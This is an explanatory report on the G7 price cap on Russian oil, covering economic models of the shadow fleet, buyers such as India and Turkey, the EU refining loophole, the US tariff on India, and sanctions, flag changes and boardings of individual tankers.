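Cardoso and colleagues built their model around this incentive. They treat Russia as a single exporter with two ways to sell oil. It can use Western services and receive the cap, or it can use its own fleet and receive the world price less $15, which stands for longer voyages, dearer insurance and other costs of evasion. The fleet's capacity limits how much it can sell in the second way. Its profit in each quarter is:

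profit = cap × Q + (P − 15) × X − production costs − cost of new tankers

Here Q is the number of barrels sold at the cap, X the number carried by the fleet and P the world price. Russia chooses how much to sell and how many ships to add to maximize its total profit over 20 years, discounting later profits at 15% a year. Doubling the capacity it adds in a quarter quadruples the cost, so Russia expands the fleet gradually.

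The model starts with a fleet that can carry 2 million barrels a day. Russia always fills the fleet first because fleet sales earn more than sales at the cap. It then sells more oil at the cap until the next barrel would cost more to produce than the cap price. With a $60 cap, total exports come to about 5 million barrels a day. At first, each new ship moves oil from Western tankers to Russian ones without changing the total, so the world price stays the same. After about two years, the fleet carries all 5 million barrels and Russia stops selling at the cap. The fleet's capacity keeps growing towards 6.4 million barrels a day, and the world price falls.

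A lower cap cuts Russia's income from sales under the cap but, as the previous section explained, raises the world price, which Russia earns on oil the shadow fleet carries. The net result depends on how much the fleet carries. With the model's inputs, cutting the cap from $60 to $50 a barrel raises the world price from about $97 to $107. If the fleet carries 3 million barrels a day, Russia gains about $30 million a day on them and loses about $15 million on its other sales. If the fleet carries only 2 million, Russia gains $20 million and loses $25 million. For a small cut from $60, Russia breaks even when the fleet carries just over half of its exports, and the fleet now carries about two-thirds.

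A lower cap also makes Russia expand the fleet faster. Cardoso and colleagues compare the $60 cap with a complete ban on Western services. In the first quarter, after paying for new tankers, Russia earns $5.5 billion under the ban and $8.9 billion under the cap. In the second quarter it earns more under the ban, $11.7 billion against $10.6 billion, and this continues until the end of the second year. Over 20 years, both measures reduce Russia's profits by more than 23%, the cap by slightly more. The cap that reduces profits most is $69.35, higher than any the coalition has used for crude.

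### Enforcement and attacks on the fleet

Cardoso and colleagues then consider the case where Russia cheats by selling oil above the cap on Western ships. The authorities audit a share of suspicious cargoes. A seller caught cheating must sell the oil at the cap and pay a fine of $10 a barrel, leaving $50. When the fleet's oil earns about $82 a barrel, a cheat with a one-in-five chance of being audited can expect about $75 (0.2 × $50 + 0.8 × $82). Cheating remains more profitable than obeying the cap until the authorities audit about two-thirds of these cargoes.

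Stricter audits reduce Russia's profit at first but also give it a reason to buy ships. Between the fifth and nineteenth quarters, Russia earns more under perfect enforcement than when the authorities audit only one cargo in five. The total difference is small. Measured from the twelfth quarter, Russia's future profits are worth $384.3 billion under perfect enforcement and $380.6 billion under weak enforcement.

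Removing tankers has a different effect, because it takes away Russia's better-paid route. Cardoso and colleagues simulate a sudden loss in the twelfth quarter that returns the fleet to its size two years earlier:

| Enforcement of the cap before and after the loss | Fleet, million barrels a day | Change in Russia's future profits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, then weak | 4.2 to 2.9 | −1.9% |
| Weak, then perfect | 4.2 to 2.9 | −0.05% |
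| Perfect, then perfect | 5.7 to 3.5 | +1.2% |
| Perfect, then weak | 5.7 to 3.5 | −1.7% |

Losing shadow fleet ships hurts Russia when Western tankers can take over the cargoes, legally or not. Exports and the world price then stay the same, and Russia earns less on the oil that moves to those tankers. If perfect enforcement has already pushed all the oil onto the shadow fleet, losing ships cuts exports, and the higher price more than makes up for the lost sales. The effects are modest because Russia rebuilds the fleet. If the coalition destroyed the whole fleet and prevented Russia from replacing it, Russia's future profits would fall by 40%, to $230 billion. A lower cap would then hurt Russia, because it would have no other way to sell its oil.

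### How well the surprising result holds up

The claim that a tighter cap helps Russia rests on small differences, and plausible changes in the assumptions reverse them. Cardoso and colleagues report the points at which a full ban begins to hurt Russia more than the $60 cap:

| Assumption | Value in the model | Ban hurts more above | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in other producers' output when the price rises 1% | 0 | about 0.10% | 0.01% to 0.15% |
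| Fall in world demand when the price rises 1% | 0.125% | about 0.23% | 0 to 0.4% |
| Share of each extra dollar of profit from evasion that goes to buyers and middlemen | 0 | about 2 cents | about 33 cents |

The last row is the most damaging. The model fixes the cost of evasion at $15 a barrel, whatever the world price, but if Russia has no legal alternative, its customers can demand a larger discount. Cardoso and colleagues derived the figure of 33 cents from the discount on Urals, which was about $36 shortly after the invasion and later settled near $15. When they include the 33 cents, the discount under a ban never falls below about $25, and the ban hurts Russia considerably more than the cap. Kilian and colleagues' work on India's bargaining power, described in the previous section, also suggests that buyers took a large share.

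The model's production costs are questionable too. It assumes that the cost of an extra barrel rises steadily from $17 to $80 as exports approach their pre-war level, so a $60 cap makes about a third of those barrels unprofitable. Johnson and colleagues put the cost at most Russian fields between $5 and $20. If they are right, a cap of $60 or even $45 still leaves a profit on nearly every barrel, and Russia has little reason to cut exports. Exports stayed roughly steady after December 2022. Some of the oil above the cap moved on Western ships with false papers. The weak-enforcement version of the model allows for this but still implies a drop in exports of nearly a fifth. When Cardoso and colleagues tested cost curves that stay low for longer and then rise steeply, the ban became the harsher measure at a curvature close to the one that best matches Russia's actual output.

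In most of these tests, the cap and the ban cost Russia similar amounts, and both cost it far more than no sanctions. The model is therefore better evidence that the exact level of the cap matters little once Russia can buy ships than that a lower cap helps Russia. Cardoso and colleagues defend their assumption about other producers by noting that none increased supply when the cap began. The assumption may not hold for a measure that raised the price sharply for several years.

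### A theory with price swings and market power

Johnson, Rachel and Wolfram reach a different conclusion about low caps. Johnson and Wolfram helped design the policy, Wolfram as a US Treasury official. In the three authors' model, the oil price fluctuates, Russia is large enough to influence it, the Russian government cannot easily borrow to cover a bad year, and the shadow fleet's size is fixed.

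As the first section explained, a cap on every barrel would remove Russia's reason to hold back oil. The American Economic Association reports Wolfram's estimate that a perfectly enforced $60 cap would cost Russia as much as losing more than half of its oil reserves. But if the shadow fleet can carry about a third of Russia's normal output, the cap's harm to Russia falls by roughly two-thirds.

The fleet also gives Russia a reason to withhold oil again. When the market is tight, it can stop selling at the cap and export only through the fleet, which pushes the world price even higher. In the model, Russia stops all sales at the cap once the price would exceed $150 even without its own influence. This can cut its immediate profit by as much as half, but it can sell the withheld oil later. At prices between about $60 and $120, it still sells more than it would without a cap. Russia has more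 reason to wait if it expects the coalition to drop the cap soon.

A lower cap therefore hurts Russia more in this model, but it also increases the risk of a price spike. The best cap rises with the amount of evasion. If Russia can move a sixth of its normal output outside the cap, the best cap is about $55 a barrel for a government that worries a great deal about price spikes and $20 for one more intent on hurting Russia. If evasion is widespread, the best cap for both is about $100.

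Much of the disagreement with Cardoso and colleagues comes from two assumptions. Johnson and colleagues assume that Russia cannot respond to a low cap by buying more ships, which probably makes low caps look more effective than they are. Cardoso and colleagues assume that Russia ignores its own effect on the world price. When they drop that assumption, a lower cap reduces Russia's profits only slightly instead of raising them. They argue that Russia's oil companies compete for exports rather than acting as one seller, while Johnson and colleagues stress Russia's size and its membership of OPEC+, the group of producers that sets output quotas. Russia did not cut its exports sharply in 2022 or 2023, but this does not settle the matter. Prices were far below $150, and in Johnson and colleagues' theory a large producer would also have kept selling at those prices.

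Both groups consider the fleet's size critical. Johnson and colleagues recommend sanctions on tanker purchases because a smaller fleet would make a lower cap safer.

### The fleet in October 2026 and what it costs

In October 2026 the shadow fleet carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels a day that Russia exported by sea, according to the KSE Institute. It made up 184 of the 285 tankers used. Each of the 184 ships carried about 600,000 barrels on average that month, or roughly one cargo. Since a voyage to India and back takes longer than a month, the fleet needs many more ships than load in any one month. This is partly why Kaca and Pastucha's figure of 700 is so much higher.

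The fleet carries about 67% of exports, the same share as estimated for August 2024. In the model of Cardoso and colleagues, a $60 cap leads Russia to give up Western services by about the end of 2024, but a third of its oil still depends on them. One reason is that Russian crude fell below $60 in 2025, so sellers had less need of their own ships. Governments also sanctioned hundreds of tankers, and the model's main results leave out these sanctions. The model's estimate of the fleet's growth is rough because it counts all Russian oil sent to China, India, Turkey and the Middle East as shadow-fleet oil, even cargoes on Western ships.

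Evasion still costs Russia money. If the $10 billion fleet lasts five years and carries 3.6 million barrels a day, the ships cost about $1.50 a barrel. That is much less than the $15 in the model, but most of the $15 pays for longer voyages to Asia, which the embargo would have required even on Western tankers. Russia also pays intermediaries who charge a premium for the risk, and some tankers carry armed guards. Kaca and Pastucha found that stricter enforcement in late 2025 and 2026 led to longer routes and forced Russia to accept lower prices. If Russia has recovered only the $2.2 billion estimated in *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed*, the fleet has earned back less than a quarter of its price, and the payback example is too optimistic for the fleet as a whole. But the fleet protects Russia against a complete ban on Western services, and that protection could be worth more than the extra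 income from individual cargoes.

Russia will have to keep spending because many of the ships are so old that they will need replacing within a few years. In October 93% of the shadow tankers were over 15 years old, and in December 2025 the average age of the world's shadow tankers was 22, compared with about 13 for all tankers in 2024. Controls on tanker sales came too late to prevent the first round of purchases, but they could still make the next one slower and more expensive.

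## India and other buyers outside the coalition

India and China took most of the oil that Europe stopped buying. Before the war the EU bought about half of Russia's oil exports. Between December 2022 and August 2026, China bought 50% of Russia's crude exports, India 37%, and Turkey and the EU 5% each (Wickenden and Levi, 2026, *August 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*).

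The biggest change was in India, since China had long been a customer, partly by pipeline. S&P Global (2022) reported that Russia shipped India no Urals crude in February 2022 and 627,000 barrels a day in April. *The Impact of U.S. Sanctions and Tariffs on India's Russian Oil Imports* (Sahai, 2025) reports that Russian oil made up about 2.5% of India's crude imports before the war. Its share was 21.6% in the financial year to March 2023 and about 36% in each of the next two years. Some of this oil replaced supplies from the Middle East, West Africa and the United States, but Kilian and colleagues found that most of it reflected additional demand. Indian refineries sold some of the fuel they made at home and exported the rest at world prices.

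Turkey buys much less crude than India but depends more on Russia. MarineLink (2026) reported that Russian oil made up 48% of Turkey's seaborne crude imports in 2025, compared with 30% of India's. Turkey has also been the largest buyer of Russia's refined products since the embargo began.

### A trade that Washington encouraged

Most of this trade was legal, because none of the three countries belongs to the coalition. In November 2022 the US Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, told Reuters that Indian companies could pay any price if they avoided Western services. In the interview, which Hart Energy published, she said she was happy for India, China or Africa to get Russian oil at a bargain. An Indian official told Reuters that India would probably not follow the cap.

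The designers expected buyers outside the coalition to use the cap to bargain, because a buyer who supplied its own tanker could offer slightly more than the cap and still pay far less than the world price. In February 2023, Treasury official Ben Harris said that discounts on sales outside the cap had grown since it began, and attributed this to buyers' stronger bargaining position (Harris 2023, *Remarks by Assistant Secretary for Economic Policy Ben Harris*). He named emerging and lower-income countries as the main direct beneficiaries.

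The discount to Brent on Urals delivered to Indian ports grew from $5–8 a barrel in October 2022 to $10–11 in November and $12–15 in December, according to traders quoted by The Express Tribune. But the discount was already growing in November, before the cap took effect, and the embargo began on the same day as the cap. The cap also gave Indian buyers little bargaining power in early 2023, because Urals was already selling well below it.

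Officials and economists also disagreed about how much of the trade the cap covered. The U.S. Treasury (2023) cited a public report that about 75% of Russia's seaborne oil trade used no Western services. Kilian and colleagues estimated that more than half of crude shipments had Western insurance in mid-2023. If they are right, the coalition had more influence over sales to India than the Treasury believed.

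### Who kept the discount

Russia loses the full discount at its own port, but Indian refiners gain only what is left after transport costs. The table compares the discounts at the port and at the refinery. The March 2023 prices come from Kilian and colleagues. For late 2025, the port figures come from S&P Global and the refiners' discounts from Euromaidan Press' *Desperate for buyers, Russia throws India its biggest oil discounts yet* (2025).

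| Discount on Urals, $ a barrel | At the Russian port | To the Indian refiner | Shipping, insurance and middlemen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 34 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| October 2025 | 12.3 | about 3 | about 9 |
| November 2025 | 14.2 | about 7 | about 7 |

Indian refiners kept about half of the discount in March 2023 and about a quarter in October 2025. Their share returned to about half in November, after the United States announced sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil exporters. The 2025 rows are rough because they compare monthly averages at the port with single quotations in India. The last column is probably mostly the cost of the longer voyage.

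Traders initially kept a larger share of the discount on Russian oil. In April 2022 some Urals cargoes sold for almost $40 below Brent, but few sellers were willing to handle Russian oil, and BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that this lack of competition kept prices high for Indian refiners. The refiners' discounts grew as more traders entered the market.

Sahai puts Indian refiners' gain from the shift to Russian oil at about $12.20 a barrel. By August 2025 the discount on delivered Urals had shrunk to about $2.50, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Why India’s Russian oil imports sparked US tariffs amid Ukraine peace talks* (2025). Losing Russian oil would still have cost India more than that, because it would have had to bid against other buyers for replacement oil. Semafor's *Trump tariffs won’t stop Russian oil flow to India*, by an employee of the data company Kpler, estimates the cost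 at $3 billion to $5 billion a year, or roughly $4 to $8 a barrel on imports of 1.7 to 2 million barrels a day.

### Russian crude that returns as diesel

Refining gives Russian oil a legal way into countries that ban it, because customs rules usually treat a product as coming from the country where it was last substantially transformed. Foreign data centres give Chinese companies a comparable route, since the chips stay abroad and only the computed results cross the border.

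The origin of refined fuel is hard to prove because refineries mix crude from different countries before distilling it into petrol, diesel and other products, and a sample of the diesel does not normally show where the crude came from. Researchers therefore estimate origin from the refinery's overall crude supply. If 40% of that crude is Russian, they assume that 40% of every product it exports is Russian too, though the real proportion in a given cargo may be quite different.

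The EU banned fuel made from Russian crude from 21 January 2026. S&P Global (2025) reported that the EU's guidance forbids "mass balancing", so a refinery that uses 40% Russian crude cannot declare 60% of its diesel free of Russian oil and sell that part to Europe. *Assessing the Closure of the EU's Refining Loophole* (Katinas, Hilgenstock and Risinger, 2026) describes two ways to comply. A refinery with separate distillation units can document that it kept Russian crude out of the unit that made the fuel. Any other refinery must show that it received no Russian crude in the 60 days before the shipment. Importers can use a statement from the refinery as supporting evidence, so the ban has some of the same weakness as the price cap's attestations.

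Katinas and colleagues studied eleven refineries in India, Turkey, Brunei and Georgia. EU imports of fuel made from Russian crude at these refineries fell by 69% between the second half of 2025 and February to April 2026, and imports from the Indian refineries fell by 97%. Of the roughly 55,000 barrels a day that the EU still imported, around 50,000 came from two refineries in Turkey and one in Georgia that apparently had no separate units.

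The ban probably did much less to reduce demand for Russian crude. Jamnagar in western India, the world's largest refinery, can run Russian oil in one unit while supplying Europe from another. The Turkish company Tüpraş stopped using Russian crude at its İzmir refinery but increased it at İzmit. An analyst at the consultancy Energy Aspects told MarineLink that more Indian diesel would probably go to Africa, which would free Middle Eastern diesel for Europe. The eleven refineries used 28% less Russian crude, but Katinas and colleagues think US sanctions on Russian producers were probably an important cause.

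In October 2026, refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude exported €1.6 billion of oil products to countries with sanctions on Russia, according to Wickenden. Twelve shipments from refineries that process Russian crude reached EU ports despite the ban, compared with seven in September and twenty in August. Some of these shipments may have been legal because they came from separate units that don't use Russian crude. The €1.6 billion includes fuel made from other countries' oil. In August, Wickenden and Levi estimated that Russian crude accounted for €189 million of the €510 million that such refineries sold to sanctioning countries. If that proportion held in October, the Russian part was about €600 million.

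Much of this trade breaks no rule. The United States bans Russian oil but not fuel that other countries make from it. In August it bought €143 million of products from the Jamnagar refinery, which had bought 38% of its crude from Russia over the previous three months. Britain has allowed imports of diesel and jet fuel made from Russian crude until January 2027. The EU exempts countries that export more crude than they import from its ban on fuel made from Russian crude, even though their refineries may buy Russian oil.

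The Kulevi refinery in Georgia continued to supply the EU after the ban, even though there was proof that it had used only Russian crude since it opened in October 2025. In July 2026 the EU adopted a ban on dealings with Kulevi, which takes effect after six months.

EU sanctions imposed in 2025 made the Indian refiner Nayara Energy, in which Rosneft holds 49%, more dependent on Russia. Other suppliers cut Nayara off, and by early November S&P Global found that Nayara's imports of Russian crude had more than doubled. In the first eight months of 2026, its Vadinar refinery used only Russian crude. When Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian refineries caused fuel shortages that summer, Rosneft bought 120,000 tonnes of Vadinar's petrol and shipped it back to Russia.

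### The American tariff on India

On 27 August 2025 the United States added a 25% tariff on most Indian goods, on top of an existing 25%, to penalize India for buying Russian oil. India sells the United States more than $80 billion of goods a year, so even with some products exempt, it had far more at stake than the $3 billion to $5 billion it saved on oil. But the tariff hurt Indian exporters while refiners kept the savings, so it could work only if the Indian government made refiners stop buying Russian oil.

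The government did not do so that autumn. State refiners had paused their purchases in early August because the discounts were too small, and they resumed buying when discounts widened. India received 11.4 million barrels of Russian crude in the tariff's first six days, from 27 August to 1 September, or about 1.9 million a day (Business Today, 2025). In October President Trump said that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had promised to stop the purchases, but Indian refiners contradicted this and shipping data showed no reduction, according to Euromaidan Press' *India blinks*.

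Weekly shipping figures collected by Sahai allow a comparison of the tariff with the sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil. Russian shipments to India averaged 1.46 million barrels a day in the four weeks before the tariff took effect and 1.43 million in the eight weeks after it. They fell to 1.13 million in September, but many refineries were closed for maintenance at the time, and shipments recovered while the tariff was still in force. In the two weeks after the sanctions were announced on 22 October, shipments averaged 1.05 million, though this figure is less reliable because some tankers declare their destination late.

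Arrivals in India followed the same pattern, delayed by the voyage. The figures below, in millions of barrels a day, come from DT Next's *Russian oil buy by India dips a tad in Jan* (2026) and IANS's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026).

| Month | Imports of Russian crude | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.84 | Tariff in force, sanctions from 21 November |
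| December 2025 | 1.2 | Tariff and sanctions in force |
| January 2026 (three weeks) | 1.1 | Tariff and sanctions in force |
| July 2026 | 2.8 | Tariff gone, Gulf supplies disrupted |
| October 2026 | 2.05 | Gulf supplies recovering |
| November 2026 | 1.65 | Gulf supplies recovering further |

Business Recorder's *OPEC regains share in India as Russian oil imports slump in December* gives a smaller fall in India's Russian oil imports for December, 22% instead of about a third. In January, Russia's share of India's oil imports was 21.2%, the lowest since late 2022, according to India Weekly's *India’s Russian oil imports hit three-year low* (2026).

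Which companies cut their purchases also suggests that the sanctions mattered more than the tariff. If the government had been responding to the tariff, state refiners should have cut first. Instead, the private company Reliance halved its Jamnagar refinery's intake of Russian crude in December, while state refiners reduced theirs by 15%. State refiners bought from Russian suppliers that were not under sanctions. Reliance does business worldwide and had more to lose if the United States penalised it for dealing with Rosneft. It also sold fuel to Europe, so the EU's approaching ban gave it another reason to stop.

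Vaibhav Raghunandan, an analyst at CREA, told EnterpriseAM (2026) that sanctions explained the decline better than American diplomatic pressure. The timing supports him, since the tariff alone had almost no visible effect on shipments in eight weeks. But the sanctions and the tariff were both in force throughout the decline, so the evidence cannot show what the sanctions would have achieved without the tariff.

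The tariff may have had more influence on India's promises and its purchases from the United States. American crude rose from about 3% of India's oil imports in 2024 to 10.7% in October 2025, though the two countries had already agreed on a goal of expanding trade before the tariff. On 2 February 2026 Trump announced a deal to lower tariffs on most Indian goods from 50% to 18%, according to EY's *New Executive Orders modify India tariffs* (2026). The extra oil tariff ended on 7 February. The White House's *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (2026) cites India's commitment to stop importing Russian oil, directly or indirectly, as a reason. It told the Commerce Department to watch for new purchases, and the president could restore the tariff if India resumed them.

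That threat lasted only until 20 February, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariff does not authorise tariffs, according to the news alerts published with Walczyk (2026), *IEEPA India Adjusted to Remove Russia Oil 25% Tariff*. Washington could still use the same law to impose sanctions, but it would need another legal basis for a new tariff on India.

The war with Iran then made Russian oil much harder for India to give up. Between February and April, India's imports from the Gulf averaged 1.75 million barrels a day, 55% less than in the previous three months, while its imports from Russia rose by 7%. The United States also issued temporary waivers for Russian oil. By July, five months after the White House had recorded India's promise to stop, India was buying more Russian crude than ever. In October it spent a record €6.4 billion on Russian fossil fuels,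 including coal, because prices were high, but it bought about a quarter less crude than in July.

Purchases fell again in November. Kpler attributes this to better supplies from Saudi Arabia and Iraq, smaller discounts on Russian oil and high freight costs.

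## Sanctions on individual tankers

An Indian refiner may refuse Russian oil because the tanker carrying it is under sanctions, even when the seller is not. Western governments encourage this by adding individual tankers to their sanctions lists. By August 2026 the United States, the EU and Britain had listed 740 tankers between them, according to Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions*. A port or bank can act on a listing only if it recognises the ship, which may have changed its name, owner and flag since it was listed.

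### How to follow a ship

Every large merchant ship has a seven-digit number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, which stays with the hull for the ship's whole life. The seventh digit checks the other six. When those six are multiplied by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn, the sum of the results must end in the seventh digit. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) gives the number of the tanker *Smyrtos* as 9389100. The sum is 63 + 18 + 40 + 36 + 3 + 0 = 160, which correctly ends in 0. The check catches typing errors, but it cannot stop a crew from copying another ship's valid number.

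With these numbers, researchers can trace a ship through any change of name or flag. *The Role of the Russian Flag in Shadow Fleet Operations* (Petrenko, Kravtsev et al., 2026), a KSE Institute paper, traced the 82 tankers that exported oil under the Russian flag in the first quarter of 2026. Forty-seven had changed flag at least three times since 2022, including one that had changed nine times.

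International rules also require large ships to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts position, course and speed every few seconds while the ship is moving. Every few minutes it sends the ship's name, IMO number, destination and draught (the depth of the hull below the water). Coastal stations and satellites pick up the signals, and commercial firms sell the combined tracks. The position normally comes from satellite navigation, but the crew type in the destination and draught.

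Analysts check AIS against sources the crew does not control. Ports record arrivals and departures, and public databases list each ship's flag and manager. In daylight and clear weather, satellite photographs show a ship's actual position. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud, though their images may show little more than a hull's position, length and heading.

### How crews hide a ship, and how analysts find it

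The simplest way to hide a port call is to switch off AIS. At 12 knots, a tanker that stops transmitting for three days and reappears in the same place could have sailed 288 nautical miles to a port, spent a day loading and come back. If its draught has grown from 8 metres to 14, it has almost certainly taken on oil. The crew can enter a false draught, but a photograph shows how much of the hull is above the water.

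Crews can also broadcast a false position, a practice known as spoofing. A tanker loading at Kozmino might appear on the map to be waiting off Japan. Brookings' *Increase pressure or silently acquiesce*, from June 2025, explains that spoofing let tankers carry oil above the price cap and still keep their coalition insurance, because the insurer had no sign of a visit to Russia. Analysts look for tracks that no ship could sail, such as sudden jumps or perfect circles, and then check satellite images. If the images show empty water at the reported position and a tanker of the right length at a Russian berth, the signal is false. Location checks on AI chips raise the same problem, since the owner controls the device that reports its position.

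A third method is to move the oil between ships at sea. One tanker loads in the Baltic, meets another off southern Europe and pumps the cargo across, sometimes adding it to oil from elsewhere. The second ship can then deliver the oil without having visited Russia. Analysts look for two tankers that lie side by side for a day or so and then separate, one sitting higher in the water than before and the other lower. Oil may change ships several times on one voyage, and each transfer makes its origin harder to prove.

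Detection usually comes after the oil has moved. The rules then leave punishing the ship largely to its flag state, the country where the owner has registered it. Owners of shadow tankers choose flag states that rarely impose penalties.

### What a listing does

An American listing cuts a tanker off from the US dollar, the main currency of the oil trade. It also exposes foreign companies that deal with the tanker to penalties, known as secondary sanctions. An Indian port or Chinese refinery that handles the ship could lose its own access to dollars. An EU listing closes European ports to the ship and forbids European companies to serve it, and British listings work similarly, but neither threatens the Indian port with penalties. A tanker that sails from the Baltic to Asia with Russian insurance may therefore lose little from a European listing.

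On 12 October 2023, the United States first put tankers on its sanctions list for breaking the price cap. The two ships, the *Yasa Golden Bosphorus* and the *SCF Primorye*, had carried crude priced above the cap while using American services. The *SCF Primorye* has since dropped "SCF", the initials of Sovcomflot, from its name and switched from the Liberian to the Russian flag. Petrenko and colleagues found it exporting Russian oil in early 2026.

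The US Treasury sanctioned 183 ships on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Biden left office, bringing its total to 216. It also sanctioned two large oil producers, Gazprom Neft and Surgutneftegas. By September 2026 the Trump administration had added no Russian tankers. The EU's list, by contrast, grew from 25 ships in July 2024 to 671 in July 2026, and Britain's grew from 17 to 621, according to Brooks and Harris (2026) in *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions*.

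### The fall in listed ships' activity

Robin Brooks and Ben Harris of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have led the main attempt to measure the effect of these listings, using Bloomberg data on daily tanker departures from Russian ports. Harris is a former US Treasury official.

The June 2025 Brookings study sorted shadow tankers into seven groups, according to whether the US, the EU, Britain or some combination of them had listed each ship. It compared how much oil each group carried in February to May 2025 with the same months of 2024. Volumes fell most for the 34 ships on all three lists, and fell markedly for the other ships on the American list. Ships that only the EU had listed also carried less. A British listing on its own seemed to make little difference.

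*An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia* (Brooks and Harris, August 2025) widened the sample to include tankers that Russia owned openly. Brooks and Harris compared February to July 2025 with the same months of 2021, before the invasion. Volumes on ships under American sanctions were about 80% lower, whatever other sanctions lists the ships were on, while volumes on unlisted ships had risen by a similar percentage. They warn that these correlations do not prove that the listings caused the change.

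The result rests on fewer ships than it seems to. Only eight tankers in the sample were on the American list alone. The sample also had 62 ships on the American and EU lists, 62 on the American and British lists, and 59 on all three. But Brooks and Harris's totals imply that only 17 tankers anywhere were on the American list and exactly one of the others, so the two groups of 62 must consist mostly of the same 59 ships. For those ships, the data cannot separate the effect of the American listing from that of the European ones.

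The timing also favours the American list. The United States had listed its ships before February 2025, whereas the EU added 189 in late May and more in July, and Britain added 119 in May. Many ships on the European lists had therefore not yet been added for most of the six months.

The Brookings follow-up from September 2026 avoids the timing problem by tracking only the American-listed ships over several years. The 134 of these 216 ships in the Bloomberg data carried an average of 35 million barrels a month in 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of Russia's seaborne exports, but only 7 million a month in 2025. Some may have lost cargoes because the Treasury sanctioned two producers on the same day. Even so, an 80% fall lasting a year is strong evidence that buyers and ports took the American list seriously.

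The evidence for the European lists is weaker. Brooks and Harris found that shadow tankers and other non-Western ships increased their share of the Baltic trade from about 25% to 70% by 2025. They concluded that European listings alone had not significantly constrained Russia's exports, though nobody can observe how much those ships would have carried without the listings.

### Other ships took the cargoes

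Sanctioning a tanker can idle it without reducing the amount of oil Russia sells. The quarterly figures in Petrenko and colleagues' paper track the cargoes after January 2025. "Other tankers" here are mostly ships with a coalition owner or insurer.

| Seaborne exports, million barrels | Shadow fleet | Other tankers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 344.0 | 170.4 | 514.4 |
| January to March 2025 | 300.7 | 211.3 | 512.0 |
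| April to June 2025 | 275.0 | 244.6 | 519.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 289.4 | 213.4 | 502.8 |

Russia's total oil exports fell by less than 1% in the quarter of the large US tanker listing. Russia used 730 tankers that quarter, 55 more than in the previous one. By the spring, the shadow fleet was carrying a fifth less oil than before the listing, and other tankers were carrying 44% more. This switch was easier because the price of Russian crude had fallen below the $60 cap by May. The switch therefore probably cost Russia more through idle ships than through lower prices.

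Tankers under American sanctions began to return to service in 2026. Brookings found that their volumes had risen in recent months, most clearly in July. The return may have started earlier, since 49 of the 82 Russian-flagged tankers that exported oil in the first quarter were under American sanctions. If those 49 carried a proportionate share of the group's 56.5 million barrels, they moved about 11 million barrels a month. The 134 ships that Brookings tracks averaged 7 million a month in 2025.

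Brookings attributes the recovery to a fading fear of secondary sanctions, because the Trump administration has not punished companies for using listed Russian tankers. The war with Iran is another likely cause, since it made tankers more valuable and led to the American waivers. Both factors were present in 2026, so the data cannot show how much each contributed. Congress is considering a bill that would let the Treasury list a ship with less evidence of its own if the EU or Britain had already listed it.

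Wickenden reported that by October 2026 listed shadow tankers carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil. Unlisted shadow tankers carried about 3% that month. A year earlier, according to Katinas and Raghunandan in *Sanctioned tankers transported 44% of Russian crude in October*, listed shadow tankers carried 44% of Russia's crude and unlisted ones another 18%. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures leave out refined products, but the shadow fleet's total share was almost the same in both years, at 62% in 2025 and 63% in 2026. Most of the rise in the listed tankers' share probably came from European authorities listing ships that then kept working.

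### Pressure on flag registries

A merchant ship must register with a state, which is supposed to inspect it and whose laws apply on board. Many owners choose a foreign flag for lower taxes or lighter supervision. Brooks, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Stiffening European Sanctions Against the Russian Oil Trade*, put the foreign-flagged share of the world fleet at 70% by capacity.

Western diplomats pressed these registries to expel sanctioned tankers. Panama removed hundreds, according to *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Gabon, Barbados, the Comoros, Gambia and the Cook Islands also removed ships, Maritime Data reported.

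Owners responded by moving their ships from one registry to another. CREA (2025) found 85 ships that had changed flag at least twice within six months of a listing. By September 2025, six registries that had flagged no Russian oil tankers before the invasion had 162 shadow vessels between them. *Flags of Deceit* (Brunila, 2026) uses open sanctions data to confirm that listed ships were moving to the registries of countries such as Cameroon and Sierra Leone. UNITED24 Media's *Why Are So Many Tankers Suddenly Flying African Flags?* reports that the average time from listing to the first change of flag fell from 85 days to 45.

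Some owners could no longer find a registry that would accept their ships, so they claimed a flag without permission or used papers from a fraudulent registry. Researchers can detect this by comparing a ship's declared flag with the IMO's records, as CREA does. CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* counted 113 ships that carried €4.7 billion of Russian oil under false flags in the first nine months of 2025. A false flag voids a ship's insurance, so the pressure on registries made part of the fleet more dangerous for the coasts it passed.

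### Boardings and their legal basis

On the high seas, normally only the flag state may stop a ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes an exception for ships without nationality, which any warship may stop to check their papers. A tanker with a false flag has no nationality, so European navies may board it. Every successful boarding in Europe up to July 2026 relied on this rule, according to *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), a report by the Estonian security think tank ICDS. Lawyers disagree on whether a state may then keep the ship, and governments usually look for an offence under their own law before they detain a vessel or prosecute its captain.

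Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden have each boarded and detained at least one shadow tanker. The pace increased in the winter of 2025–26. Windward, a maritime data company, counted nine interceptions in just over eight weeks (Schuler 2026, *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry*). These included the French navy's seizure of the *Grinch* in the Mediterranean on 22 January.

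Although only nine ships were intercepted, the risk to owners was considerable. Maritime Data estimates that more than 300 tankers in the Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan trades moved to fraudulent flags during 2025. At a rate of nine every eight weeks, interceptions would catch almost a fifth of them in a year. The owner of an intercepted ship would lose the use of it, and perhaps a cargo worth tens of millions of dollars.

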